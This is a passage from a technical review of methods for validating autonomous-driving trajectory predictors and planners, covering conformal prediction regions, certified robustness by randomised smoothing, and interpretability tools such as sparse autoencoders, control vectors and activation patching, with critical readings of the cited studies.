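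No driver could avoid some of these crashes, so a high collision rate doesn't show that the planner is bad. In one crash that Feng and colleagues generated, three vehicles closed in on the car from different sides. Steering the simulated road users can also make them behave unnaturally. When Lu and colleagues steered an early version of their model towards lower speeds, 76% of the steered road users stalled. Engineers therefore have to check whether the scene of each failure is plausible and whether a good driver would have avoided it.

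They also need to know roughly how often each event happens to decide what to fix first. A change that makes the car brake for every vehicle that might cut in could prevent a one-in-a-billion crash but cause more rear-end collisions in everyday traffic.

A wrong forecast in such a scene doesn't necessarily mean the trajectory predictor is faulty. Real drivers hardly ever do what the simulated driver is doing, so a low probability may be correct. The predictor has failed if none of its modes includes the manoeuvre while there is still time to react, or if it keeps the probability low after the manoeuvre has clearly begun.

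The developers' argument is therefore a sound reason to simulate, and a serious fault found this way is a good reason to delay a release. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the result depends on what the simulated road users can do and what the simulator leaves out. Many traffic simulators, including those in Waymo's benchmark, represent road users by their positions and sizes without simulating what the sensors detect, so they would probably miss a fault like Cruise's bus fault, which arose only when part of the bus was hidden.

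## Prediction regions and certified robustness

Conformal prediction and certified robustness give mathematical guarantees without the model of ordinary traffic that importance sampling needs. Both treat the predictor as a black box, so they work even for a neural network that nobody can interpret. Conformal prediction draws a region around each forecast, using past errors to size it so that it contains the true position at a chosen rate. Certified robustness proves a limit on how far small input errors, such as a few centimetres in a pedestrian's tracked position, can move a forecast.

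### The k-th smallest error

To use conformal prediction, an engineer collects $n$ calibration scenes that the predictor did not train on and chooses an acceptable miss rate $a$. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the predictor on each calibration scene and record its error, for example the distance between the forecast position and the true one three seconds ahead.
2. Sort the errors and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-a)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
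3. Draw a circle with that radius, $q$, around every new forecast.

With 99 scenes and a miss rate of 0.05, $k$ is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 4 metres, the planner treats everywhere within 4 metres of the forecast position as possibly occupied. For a true position $y$ and a forecast $\hat y$, the guarantee is

$$P\left(\lVert y-\hat y\rVert\le q\right)\ge 1-a.$$

Suppose the new scene and the 99 calibration scenes are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 scenes could have arrived is equally likely. The new scene's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This proof does not depend on how the network works or how accurate it is, although a poor predictor gets larger circles.

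Lower miss rates require more data, because $k$ cannot exceed $n$. A miss rate of 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration scenes, and with exactly 999 the radius is the largest error among them. With fewer scenes, no finite circle guarantees that miss rate.

The scenes should also come from separate drives, because forecasts made a tenth of a second apart have almost the same error. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) scores each drive by its worst error at each look-ahead time. A planner also needs the other road user to stay inside the regions along the whole path. If each of 12 successive regions misses 10% of the time, the share of paths that leave at least one region could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by scaling the errors for all times and road users and scoring only the largest. A single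 guarantee then covers all times and road users, but the regions are larger.

Prediction regions can be large. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed circular regions using 49,787 recorded trajectories from nuScenes and a constant-velocity predictor rather than a neural network. For a 10% miss rate six seconds ahead, the radius was 24 metres, so the circle would span more than a dozen lanes. At half a second, a radius of about 1 metre was enough.

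Prediction regions can be made smaller by improving the predictor or by choosing a better shape for the regions. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, Zhang and Alanwar (2026) trained a network that puts a separate box around each of several modes. On Argoverse 2, these boxes contained 90% of the true paths, as did a single large box around the central forecast. The reported volumes imply that the separate boxes were roughly a fifth as long in each dimension as the single box.

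### What the 95% averages over

The guarantee holds for all scenes taken together. If 2% of scenes contain a vehicle reversing out of a driveway, a 95% region could miss every one of them and still meet its target, as long as it covered 97% of the rest. The figures from Long and colleagues show a milder version of this. Their 90% radius for all vehicles was 24 metres, but covering 90% of turning vehicles would have taken 29.7 metres, so the 24-metre region must cover fewer than 90% of them.

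An engineer who lists the types of scene in advance can calibrate each one separately, provided that the car can recognise the type while driving. A 95% region for reversing vehicles needs 19 calibration scenes of that type, while a 99.9% region needs 999. Long and colleagues note that exact guarantees for each input are generally impossible without assumptions about the data, so only the average guarantee across all scenes applies to an unlisted type.

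The guarantee is also an average over the sets of calibration scenes an engineer might collect, so coverage with any one set can be lower. With 99 scenes, there is about a 5% chance that a "95%" region covers less than 91% of new ones. Long and colleagues repeated their nuScenes calibration 1,000 times, using 1,000 trajectories each time. Coverage averaged 90.1%, but it fell below 90% in 45% of the repetitions. Increasing the radius by up to 3 metres raised coverage to at least 90% in essentially every repetition.

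Regions with low miss rates are harder to make useful. Suppose a car meets one possible conflict per mile and 1% of misses lead to a serious injury. To match the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, the regions could miss only once in about 48,000 one-mile drives. A large company could collect that many calibration drives, but the radius would be about the largest error in all of them. Even the best predictor in the SAIL study was off by an average of 17 metres in its worst 1% of forecasts. A planner that avoided such large regions would seldom find a way through traffic.

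### New places, turns and speeds

Exchangeability fails when the new traffic differs from the calibration traffic, but how much this matters depends on whether the difference affects the prediction errors. When Long and colleagues calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, the 90th-percentile forecast error barely changed, from 23.9 to 23.7 metres. They explain that their simple predictor's error depends on how vehicles move rather than on the city. A neural network that has learned the layout of Boston's streets might do worse in Singapore.

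They then calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on vehicles that were turning. The regions should have covered 90% of the true positions but covered only 66.9%. A company could face a similar mismatch if a road closure sent its cars from a freeway onto small streets, even though no company would calibrate on straight driving alone.

Zhang and Alanwar found the opposite when they changed the speed. They calibrated their network on nuScenes vehicles travelling below 5 metres per second. The regions covered 89.7% of other slow vehicles and 99.8% of faster ones, against a target of 90%. Zhang and Alanwar attribute the higher coverage to fast traffic being straighter and easier to predict. Another possible reason is that the network overestimated its uncertainty at speed. The size of the regions depends on the network's estimate of the noise, which was about 94 times as large for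 fast vehicles as for stationary ones.

The paper presents this result as evidence that coverage holds under distribution shift, and argues that its theorem requires exchangeability but not identical distributions. However, exchangeable errors are always identically distributed, so the theorem doesn't apply when speeds differ between calibration and testing. Coverage rose because the faster vehicles had lower scores. Calibrating on fast vehicles and testing on slow ones would probably have lowered it.

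In another test, they trained on four pedestrian datasets and tested on a fifth, and coverage averaged 90.9%. But they calibrated on half of the fifth dataset, so the result doesn't show that an old calibration works in a new place. It does suggest that a practical approach for a company entering a new city is to collect fresh calibration drives there before removing the safety drivers, even if it doesn't retrain the network.

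### A shift the car causes itself

New calibration drives can become out of date as soon as the planner starts using the prediction regions. A car that avoids these regions drives more cautiously, and other road users respond to it, so the dynamics gap reappears between the calibration drives and actual use.

Binny and Dixit studied this effect with two or three simulated vehicles whose paths cross. They compared calibrating once, using drives in which the planners ignored uncertainty, with recalibrating repeatedly. In the repeated method, the vehicles drive with the current regions, the program computes a new radius from those drives, and these steps repeat until the radius almost stops changing. Another version also retrains the predictor in each round. A drive counts as successful if the ego vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collide.

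| Vehicles | Calibration | Target miss rate | Forecasts missed | Drives with a collision | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No regions | none | none | 43% | 57% |
| Two | Once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two | Repeated | 15% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two | Repeated, with retraining | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three | No regions | none | none | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three | Once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
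| Three | Repeated | 10% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three | Repeated, with retraining | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

With three vehicles, all of which used regions, the one-off calibration missed four times as often as it should have. The true failure rate is probably higher, because the target limits the share of drives with any miss at a given look-ahead time, while the table counts individual forecasts. For the same reason, the 0.3% miss rate with two vehicles doesn't prove that those regions were too large. The ego vehicle's wide detours, and the times it got stuck, are better evidence of that.

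Repeated calibration has a guarantee only if the process converges. Suppose widening the regions by 1 metre changes the traffic enough to alter the next radius by $L$ metres. If $L$ is below 1, the changes shrink from round to round and the radius converges, but if $L$ is above 1, they can grow. The proof also requires that small changes in the regions cause only small changes in behaviour. Real drivers may not meet this condition, since a little extra hesitation by the ego vehicle can make an oncoming driver turn first instead of waiting. In the three-vehicle simulations, the regions began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran the version without retraining for more than four rounds.

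Each round took 250 drives. On public roads, the car would make these drives with prediction regions that were not yet valid. A company could use a simulator instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to simulated drivers.

### Repairs and their assumptions

In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) calculate the most that any error score could rise when the safety margins change. If that limit is $M$, a margin of $q+M$ is valid for the new behaviour, so the guarantee holds after every update, even before the process settles. The calculation is possible because they designed the method for teams of cooperating robots, whose control rules the engineers know. Nobody knows an equivalent limit for human drivers. The method also assumes that the robots' missions are independent and come from the same distribution.

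For shifts with an outside cause, Rahaman and colleagues choose a quantity that the car can observe, such as traffic density or visibility, and train a generative model to produce artificial calibration data for any value of it. While driving, the car observes the current value, generates matching data and computes a new radius, with an extra margin for the generative model's errors. In simulations, this method led to fewer safety violations than a single fixed calibration. The guarantee requires that the chosen quantity accounts for the shift and that the engineers know a limit on the generative model's error. Neither condition is likely to hold for a new kind of event, such as a pickup being towed backwards, which has almost no effect on traffic density.

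Long and colleagues let the engineer set limits on the shift. One limit, in metres, is how much any error may grow. Another is the share of scenes that may change in any way at all. For the turning vehicles, a limit of 8 metres restored coverage to 91.8% and increased the radius from 20 to 31 metres. Combining a limit of 5 metres with one of 5% of scenes gave 96.9% coverage with a radius of nearly 37 metres. The researchers chose these limits by hand and acknowledge that every method of this kind needs such a limit. An engineer who had never recorded a turn would have had no reason to choose 8 metres over 2, which would have been too small.

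The second part of the budget, which lets a share of scenes change arbitrarily, gives no protection during new kinds of event. If that share is 2% and the target coverage is 95%, the method calibrates for 97% coverage of the familiar scenes and allows for missing all the others. The share must also be smaller than the permitted miss rate, which is 5% in this example.

Another approach is to adjust the radius continuously while driving. Rahaman and colleagues object that such methods guarantee only an average over time, not safety at a given moment. They are right, but counting the misses is still useful. The car can measure the true position a few seconds after each forecast, so it can check its regions. If 95% regions missed in 100 of the first 1,000 drives in a new city instead of about 50, chance could hardly explain it, and the company would know that its calibration no longer applied.

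### Randomised smoothing

Unlike conformal prediction, which concerns how far the forecast is from the truth, certified robustness concerns how much the forecast changes when the input is slightly wrong. Cameras and lidar never locate a pedestrian perfectly, and an attacker might add small errors on purpose. Testing the predictor on many such errors can reveal failures, but it can't prove that no other small error would cause one.

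Randomised smoothing can, for errors up to a certain size. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, start with a recorded scene and a tolerance, such as an average distance of 2 metres from the true path. They add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every past position, run the predictor, and check whether the forecast is within the tolerance. After repeating this up to 10,000 times, they compute a cautious lower estimate $p$ of the success rate. If $p$ is above one half, the certified radius is

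$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For any input error smaller than $R$, at least half of the noisy forecasts will stay within the tolerance.

This works because an error in the input only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy inputs. If the move is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the predictor receives mostly the same inputs. In the worst case, an error of size $d$ lowers the success rate from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $d$ equals the certified radius $R$. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.4 metres and 97.7% of the noisy forecasts succeed, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2 and $R$ is about 0.8 metres.

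The guarantee applies only to a smoothed version of the predictor, which runs the original on many noisy copies of the input and combines the results. A company would have to put the smoothed version in the car for the guarantee to hold.

### Certified radii and lost accuracy

Zhang and colleagues certified four pedestrian predictors in this way. On one pedestrian's track, with $\sigma$ at 0.3 metres, the radius for Trajectron++ reached 0.73 metres, the maximum under these settings, which requires every noisy run to succeed. AgentFormer got no certificate at a tolerance of 2 metres, and its radius was only 0.25 metres at a tolerance of 3 metres.

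A radius of 0.73 metres limits the combined error over all the input positions, rather than the error in each one. If all eight past positions of one pedestrian are wrong by the same distance, each can be off by 26 centimetres. If the input also includes nine neighbours with equally large errors, each position can be off by only 8 centimetres.

The tolerance is also loose. The larger test, on 500 samples from each dataset, required at least one of 20 forecasts to be within 2 metres of the true path on average. The predictors' usual error on the same measure was below 0.3 metres. A pedestrian 2 metres from the forecast position could be in the road instead of on the pavement.

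The effect of smoothing on accuracy depended on the predictor. At the highest noise level, MemoNet's average error rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres and AgentFormer's from 0.28 to 0.41. Trajectron++ and a fourth predictor, MID, became slightly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining many forecasts into 20 representative ones removed some outliers.

Their method needs the true future path, so it can certify only recorded scenes. It can help compare predictors before release, but it can't warn a moving car that a forecast is fragile. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) calculates limits on the forecast itself. For a predictor with a single output, this doesn't require the true path.

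The method takes the median of the noisy forecasts, separately for each coordinate at each moment. If the input is wrong by at most $R$, the median must stay within limits set by the $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(R/\sigma)$ percentiles of those forecasts. With both $R$ and $\sigma$ at 0.1 metres, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Doubling the noise changes them to the 31st and 69th, which usually narrows the limits but smooths out detail in the forecast. Filtering out some of the noise before the predictor runs made the limits about a third narrower for the same accuracy.

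The table gives results for input errors of up to 0.1 metres. The certified error is the distance from the true final position to the furthest point within the limits. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which the forecast runs into another pedestrian's true path, and the certified rate is the share in which another pedestrian is anywhere within the limits.

| Predictor | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Certified error | Collision rate, smoothed | Certified collision rate |
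|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing made the predictors only slightly less accurate, but the guarantees are weak. Even when input errors are at most 10 centimetres, the guarantees don't rule out a predicted collision in about half the scenes. The share of forecasts that would actually collide may be lower, because the limits allow for the worst possible pattern of errors. Bahari and colleagues also estimated the percentiles from only 100 noisy runs per forecast, which leaves some sampling error.

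A hundred runs took less than a tenth of a second on a graphics card. That may be fast enough for one pedestrian, but a car has to forecast the movements of dozens of road users several times a second. Late forecasts made driving worse in simulations by Tran and colleagues.

### Checking the original predictor

A company that doesn't want to deploy a smoothed predictor can test the original by sampling. *TRAJPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) allows every coordinate of every past position to be wrong by up to 3 centimetres. It draws thousands of inputs within those limits, measures the forecast error for each, and fits a linear function to the errors, with a margin wide enough to include every sample. The predictor passes if the function's highest value plus the margin is below 1 metre.

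The result is a statistical guarantee that, with 99% confidence, the function and its margin hold for all but 1% of the possible inputs, as drawn by the sampling program. The remaining 1% could contain a serious failure, which an attacker would look for. However, when the team attacked two of the predictors directly, they found no failure in any case that had passed. The number of samples needed grows with the number of people in the scene. Their formula requires about 4,300 for a pedestrian alone and about 33,000 for one with nine neighbours.

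Zhang and colleagues applied TrajPAC to four predictors on 15 pedestrian tracks. AgentFormer and MemoNet had nearly the same average error on these tracks, 0.39 and 0.40 metres, but they differed in robustness, which an ordinary accuracy benchmark would not have shown. TrajPAC found input changes of 3 centimetres or less that pushed the error above 1 metre on most of the tracks for AgentFormer, but on only a few for MemoNet.

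The fitted function also shows which inputs have the most influence. In one scene, neighbours walking away from the target pedestrian influenced Trajectron++ the most, while neighbours walking towards the target influenced MemoNet the most. An engineer might reasonably be suspicious of the pattern in Trajectron++.

### Small errors and new vehicles

All three studies of certified robustness used pedestrians. Each certificate covers only inputs close to one recorded scene, a limit that would also apply to cars. Certifying the forecasts for thousands of ordinary pickups would not have covered the pickup towed backwards in Phoenix, because it differed from them by more than a few centimetres of tracking error.

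Waymo also did not report that its sensors had put the pickup in the wrong place. If the input was accurate, protection against inaccurate input would not have helped. A smoothed predictor might have forecast a wrong path for the pickup with narrow certified limits around it, because the limits used by Bahari and colleagues apply to the forecast whether or not it is correct. TrajRS would have left a forecast far from the true path uncertified, but only if the testers already had a recording of a similar scene.

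These proofs also do not cover the faulty input in the Tempe crash, because Uber's system had discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. A certificate that allows each position to be wrong by 26 centimetres does not apply when the positions are missing.

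## Finding and editing concepts inside the network

Prediction regions and certificates describe a predictor's output, but not how the network computes it. To study that computation, some researchers search the network's activations, the numbers that its neurons pass from layer to layer, for concepts such as "turning left" or "car ahead". They then change a concept's strength and check whether the forecast changes as expected.

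### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to find these concepts by reading neurons one at a time. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, where the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, each as a pair of activations: (1, 0) for a car ahead, (−0.5, 0.87) for a red light and (−0.5, −0.87) for a pedestrian. An activation of −0.5 in the first neuron could then mean a red light or a pedestrian, and the second neuron is needed to tell which.

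Researchers now dispute how common this is. Cammarata argues that the tangled neurons in that early image model came from fixable design problems and weak tools, not superposition. In language models, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger language models need more neurons for each word fragment they process, about 20 times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. This debate is about image and language models, but if single neurons turn out to be readable in trajectory predictors too, engineers could skip the next step.

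### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate concepts. It turns a layer's activations $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, usually longer than $x$, and uses these to rebuild the activations:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W x)\bigr),\qquad x\approx Dz.$$

Each column of the matrix $D$ is the direction of one feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to minimise the reconstruction error $\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2$.

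Without a limit on the number of active features, different sets of strengths could produce the same activations. In the example, the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of (0, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1) both produce exactly the activations for a red light. If only one strength can be nonzero, (0, 1, 0) is the only solution, and it is easy to interpret.

Training uses no labels, so people have to name the features afterwards. In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues did this for a reduced version of Wayformer, the transformer from the earlier driving tests. Their autoencoder has 49,152 features and keeps 128 active at a time. To name a feature, they inspected the scenes that activated it most. One feature seemed to represent a slight right turn, another appeared to respond to a single recorded scene, and some had no clear meaning. Raising a feature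 they associated with left turns shifted the forecasts in randomly chosen scenes to the left.

Reconstruction also changes the predictor's forecasts. When the team passed the rebuilt activations through the rest of Wayformer, the closest new forecast was on average 26 centimetres from the original model's most probable path. This gap is small compared with the predictor's usual error of 1.35 metres, but it means the features explain a slightly different model.

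### Speed and direction in *Words in Motion*

*Words in Motion* starts from concepts that people already have and looks for them in three predictors: Wayformer, HPTR and RedMotion. The team labelled the motion of each road user by fixed rules:

- Direction is straight if the heading changes by less than 15 degrees in total, and otherwise left or right. Stationary road users get their own class.
- Speed is low below 25 km/h, moderate from 25 to 50 km/h and high above that, with a separate class for reversing.
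- Acceleration depends on how far the road user travelled compared with how far its initial speed would have taken it. A ratio below 0.9 counts as decelerating and one above 1.1 as accelerating.

A fourth label gives the type of road user, such as pedestrian or vehicle. The team then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover these labels from the network's hidden states. The probes were trained alongside the predictor but could not influence it.

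For RedMotion, the speed probe was right 94.5% of the time on Waymo's dataset and 75.3% on Argoverse 2. Always guessing "low" would be right about 62% and 53% of the time. The direction probe reached about 80% on Waymo's data, where 49% of road users travel straight. The predictors receive past speed and orientation as inputs, which makes these results less impressive. A successful speed probe shows that the network has kept this information in a simple form, but not that the forecast depends on it.

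### Adding a control vector

To test whether the forecast does depend on it, the team changed the hidden states while the network was running. They built a control vector for speed in four steps:

1. Collect hidden states, each a list of 128 numbers, for fast and for slow road users.
2. Subtract the slow states from the fast ones.
3. Use principal component analysis to reduce the differences to a single direction, $V$.
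4. Add a multiple of $V$ to the hidden state for every past moment, so that $H$ becomes $H+\tau V$.

The number $\tau$ sets the strength and sign of the change. A refined version uses a sparse autoencoder to convert the hidden states into features, takes the differences in feature space, and converts the result back into a vector of 128 numbers. The autoencoder does not run in the car, and steering adds about one millisecond to a forecast that takes 50.

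On Waymo's data, predicted speeds changed almost in proportion to $\tau$, and setting $\tau$ to −50 roughly halved them. A straight line explained 98.4% of the variation with the autoencoder and 96.9% without it, so the autoencoder added little. On Argoverse 2, where the probe was less accurate, a vector built without the autoencoder could not reduce speeds by more than 3%.

The vectors also had side effects. In one scene, increasing the speed changed the predicted route. In another, the "left" vector made a left-turning car accelerate, while applying the "right" vector strongly made it stop. The team suspects that the "right" vector cancelled the left turn in the car's past, so the car seemed not to have moved.

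The vector for speed and the one that turns a pedestrian into a vehicle are only 10.9 degrees apart, whereas two random directions in 128 dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart. The team expected some similarity, since vehicles move faster than pedestrians. But a tester who uses the speed vector to simulate a running pedestrian also makes the network's representation of that pedestrian more like a vehicle's. The autoencoder, which was meant to make the vectors more distinct, instead reduced the angle to 7.8 degrees.

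The team also tested whether a control vector could correct for unfamiliar data. They slowed the recorded futures in Waymo's validation set by stretching the first half of each path over the full eight seconds. RedMotion's minADE on these paths was 3.27 metres. With $\tau$ at −50 it fell to 1.17 metres, and the share of forecasts that missed the true path fell from 58% to 24%. Settings of −30 and −70 reduced minADE to 1.69 and 1.81 metres.

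This confirms that the vector controls speed, but it is weak evidence that the method can handle unfamiliar traffic. The team created the shift and knew how large a correction it needed. They could have corrected it without changing the network by adding a few lines of code to stretch each forecast in the same way. A real shift, such as a snowstorm, would slow some road users more than others and change their routes.

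### Features behind a driving plan

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to two end-to-end models, GTRS and iPad. Both models score many candidate paths for the ego vehicle and choose the best. The autoencoder sits directly before the scoring module, where the model has condensed its information about each candidate into one list of numbers, so each candidate has its own set of active features.

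For GTRS, they chose an autoencoder with 256 features, of which up to 64 can be active at once. They combined several ways of naming features:

- They looked at the scenes that activated a feature most.
- They grouped features that tend to be active in the same scenes.
- They traced a feature's contribution back to the camera image to see which areas it came from.
- They removed a camera or a speed input and checked which features changed.

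Two features responded to the car in front, apparently at different moments. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns. Several more "car ahead" features differed in their sensitivity to that car's distance, type and colour. Removing iPad's backward-facing camera changed none of the model's features, so iPad apparently doesn't use that camera. This is useful to know, though comparing the planned paths with and without the camera could also have revealed it.

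Motzkus and Bernhard acknowledge that they cannot give every feature a clear meaning. The image maps can also be misleading, because a feature might represent lighting or the layout of a whole scene rather than an object.

### Attribution and activation patching

A feature can be active without affecting the plan. To measure its effect, Motzkus and Bernhard used the separate parts of GTRS that predict different components of a path's score, such as collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights. Let $f_h(z)$ be the score from component $h$, $z_i$ the strength of feature $i$, and $\bar z_i$ its average strength over the dataset. Attribution patching estimates the feature's effect as

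$$\alpha_{h,i}=\frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i-\bar z_i).$$

If a feature is 4 above its average, and a small increase in it lowers the collision score at a rate of 0.02 per unit, the estimate is 4 × −0.02 = −0.08. This method is fast because one calculation per score gives the slopes for all the features, but it assumes that each slope stays constant.

Activation patching is slower and more exact. It sets the feature to its average, runs the scoring module again, and records the actual change. Averaged over scenes, the effect is

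$$I_{h,i}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f_h(z)-f_h(z^{(i\leftarrow \bar z_i)})\bigr|.$$

Motzkus and Bernhard used the quick estimate to pick candidates, measured their effects exactly, and discarded any whose effect was small compared with the largest for that score.

The "car ahead" features influenced every score, including the one for traffic lights. When the researchers chose candidate paths that would probably hit the car in front, these features had a much stronger effect on the collision scores, as they should. The researchers attribute the effect on the traffic-light score to a correlation in the recordings: a car close ahead often means that both cars are near a junction or a light. Relying on this correlation could be dangerous when the ego vehicle is the first to reach a red light, because the model can't use a car ahead as a clue.

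The patching results show that the model's traffic-light score depends on these features, but the explanation remains a hypothesis. The tests used only the ten scenes that activated each feature most, and they measured the model's predicted scores, not whether it stops at red lights. Replacing one feature with its average can also create a combination that never occurs in traffic, as deleting a road user can.

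### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve the driving by setting three features to zero in every scene. One had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The table shows the results on the NAVSIM benchmark, measured with an extended score that also covers driving direction and traffic lights, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Autoencoder inserted | Three features off |
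|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Stays in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited model closed about two-thirds of the gap to a perfect collision score and about half of the gap to a perfect score for staying in the drivable area. Traffic-light compliance barely changed because it was already almost perfect, so the experiment doesn't test whether the suspected reliance on the car ahead causes harm. Progress fell by 16%, and Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that the edited model drives more conservatively, which probably explains part of the safety gain.

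Some of the improvement only makes up for the drop in score caused by inserting the autoencoder. The original GTRS scored 0.524, so the gain over it is 0.069, not 0.096. The paper doesn't report the original model's collision or drivable-area scores.

Changing the autoencoder can shift the score by as much as this edit did. GTRS scored 0.418 with one autoencoder and 0.552 with another when no features were switched off, although both autoencoders preserved at least 98% of the variation in the activations. Small reconstruction errors therefore have large and unpredictable effects on the plan. Motzkus and Bernhard could have checked for this by switching off random sets of three features, but they don't report doing so.

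They also never say what the three features represent. The edit may well improve the model, but they found it by searching for influential numbers rather than by understanding a fault. An engineer can't predict in which scenes the edited model will behave differently, or tell whether one of the features was useful in some rare scene.

### Checking the names

A better way to check whether a feature is named correctly is to change the scene and the feature separately and compare the effects. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) did this with a small single-camera planner in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. They edited images to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, kept the car's past motion and route the same, and noted which features changed. They then increased those features directly in unedited scenes. If a feature represents a red light,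 increasing it should make the car brake.

The change in braking had the expected sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. This alignment is weak, although Gagvani and colleagues call it moderate. A feature's strong response to a red light is therefore poor evidence that the feature makes this planner stop.

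The names given to features may also fit poorly. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested features from three driving world models that also plan the car's path. They used labelled images to measure how well the best single feature marked out cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard sparse autoencoder averaged 0.24, while their method, which groups related features and links neighbouring parts of the image, reached 0.35. Better reconstruction did not guarantee a closer match to the labels, since one type of autoencoder rebuilt the activations less accurately than the standard type but matched the labels better.

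Tao and colleagues also prevented simulated collisions in two scenes, once by strengthening a feature associated with cars and once by removing one associated with roads. However, they found these edits by searching the same scenes, and the changes were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the activations they altered. With changes that large, the named concepts may not be what prevented the collisions.

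### A source of hypotheses for validators

A validator can use these methods to decide what to test. For example, given the link between a car ahead and the traffic-light score, a validator could take scenes with a red light, erase the car in front, and check whether the ego vehicle still stops. If it drives on, the company has found a fault, even if the feature was named incorrectly. Engineers can test the sensitivity to a car's colour even more simply, by repainting the car and comparing the planned paths. Deletion tests can reveal reliance on particular road users, but features can also point to less obvious causes, such as a road marking or the general look of a junction.

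Editing is harder to justify as a repair. Switching off a feature takes much less work than retraining, but it affects every scene where the feature is active. A company would have to validate the edited model as thoroughly as any new release, especially since the collision score can improve while the car becomes more hesitant.

Finding no suspicious features is weak evidence that a model is safe, because nobody can show that the list of features is complete. In the Wayformer study, 22,153 of the 49,152 features never became active, and people examined only a selection of the others. Research on language models hasn't solved this problem either. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-held aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

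Features for rare scenarios are the most likely to be missing. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains a vehicle being towed backwards, and the autoencoder loses all the information specific to those scenes. If they vary about as much as other scenes, the share of variation the autoencoder preserves falls by at most about 0.01 percentage points, so creating a feature for them would barely improve the training objective.

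Feature names have a similar weakness, because people choose them by looking at the scenes that activate a feature most. A feature called "car ahead" may respond reliably to thousands of ordinary cars, but an engineer can't tell from the name whether it would respond to a pickup facing the wrong way, or what the model would then predict.

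## Whether explanations match what the model does

An explanation can be a named feature or a sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian." It is faithful if it describes what led to the model's output. Validators need faithful explanations because a plausible but wrong account of why a car braked gives no reason to expect it to brake next time. Researchers test faithfulness by changing whatever the explanation names and checking whether the output changes too.

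### Looking for hidden forecasts

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues examined three networks trained on Waymo's motion dataset:

- The behaviour-cloning model imitates the actions of recorded drivers. The team trained versions of it on between 100 and 80,000 scenes.
- The reinforcement-learning model learned to reach its destination by trial and error in a simulator, using up to 10,000 scenes.
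- SMART is a trajectory predictor that treats traffic as a sequence of tokens, much as MotionLM does.

The first two output only the ego vehicle's next action, so any forecasts of other traffic are hidden inside the network. To look for these forecasts, the team divided the area around the ego vehicle into an 8 by 8 grid and trained linear probes to predict, from the network's activations, which square a vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later.

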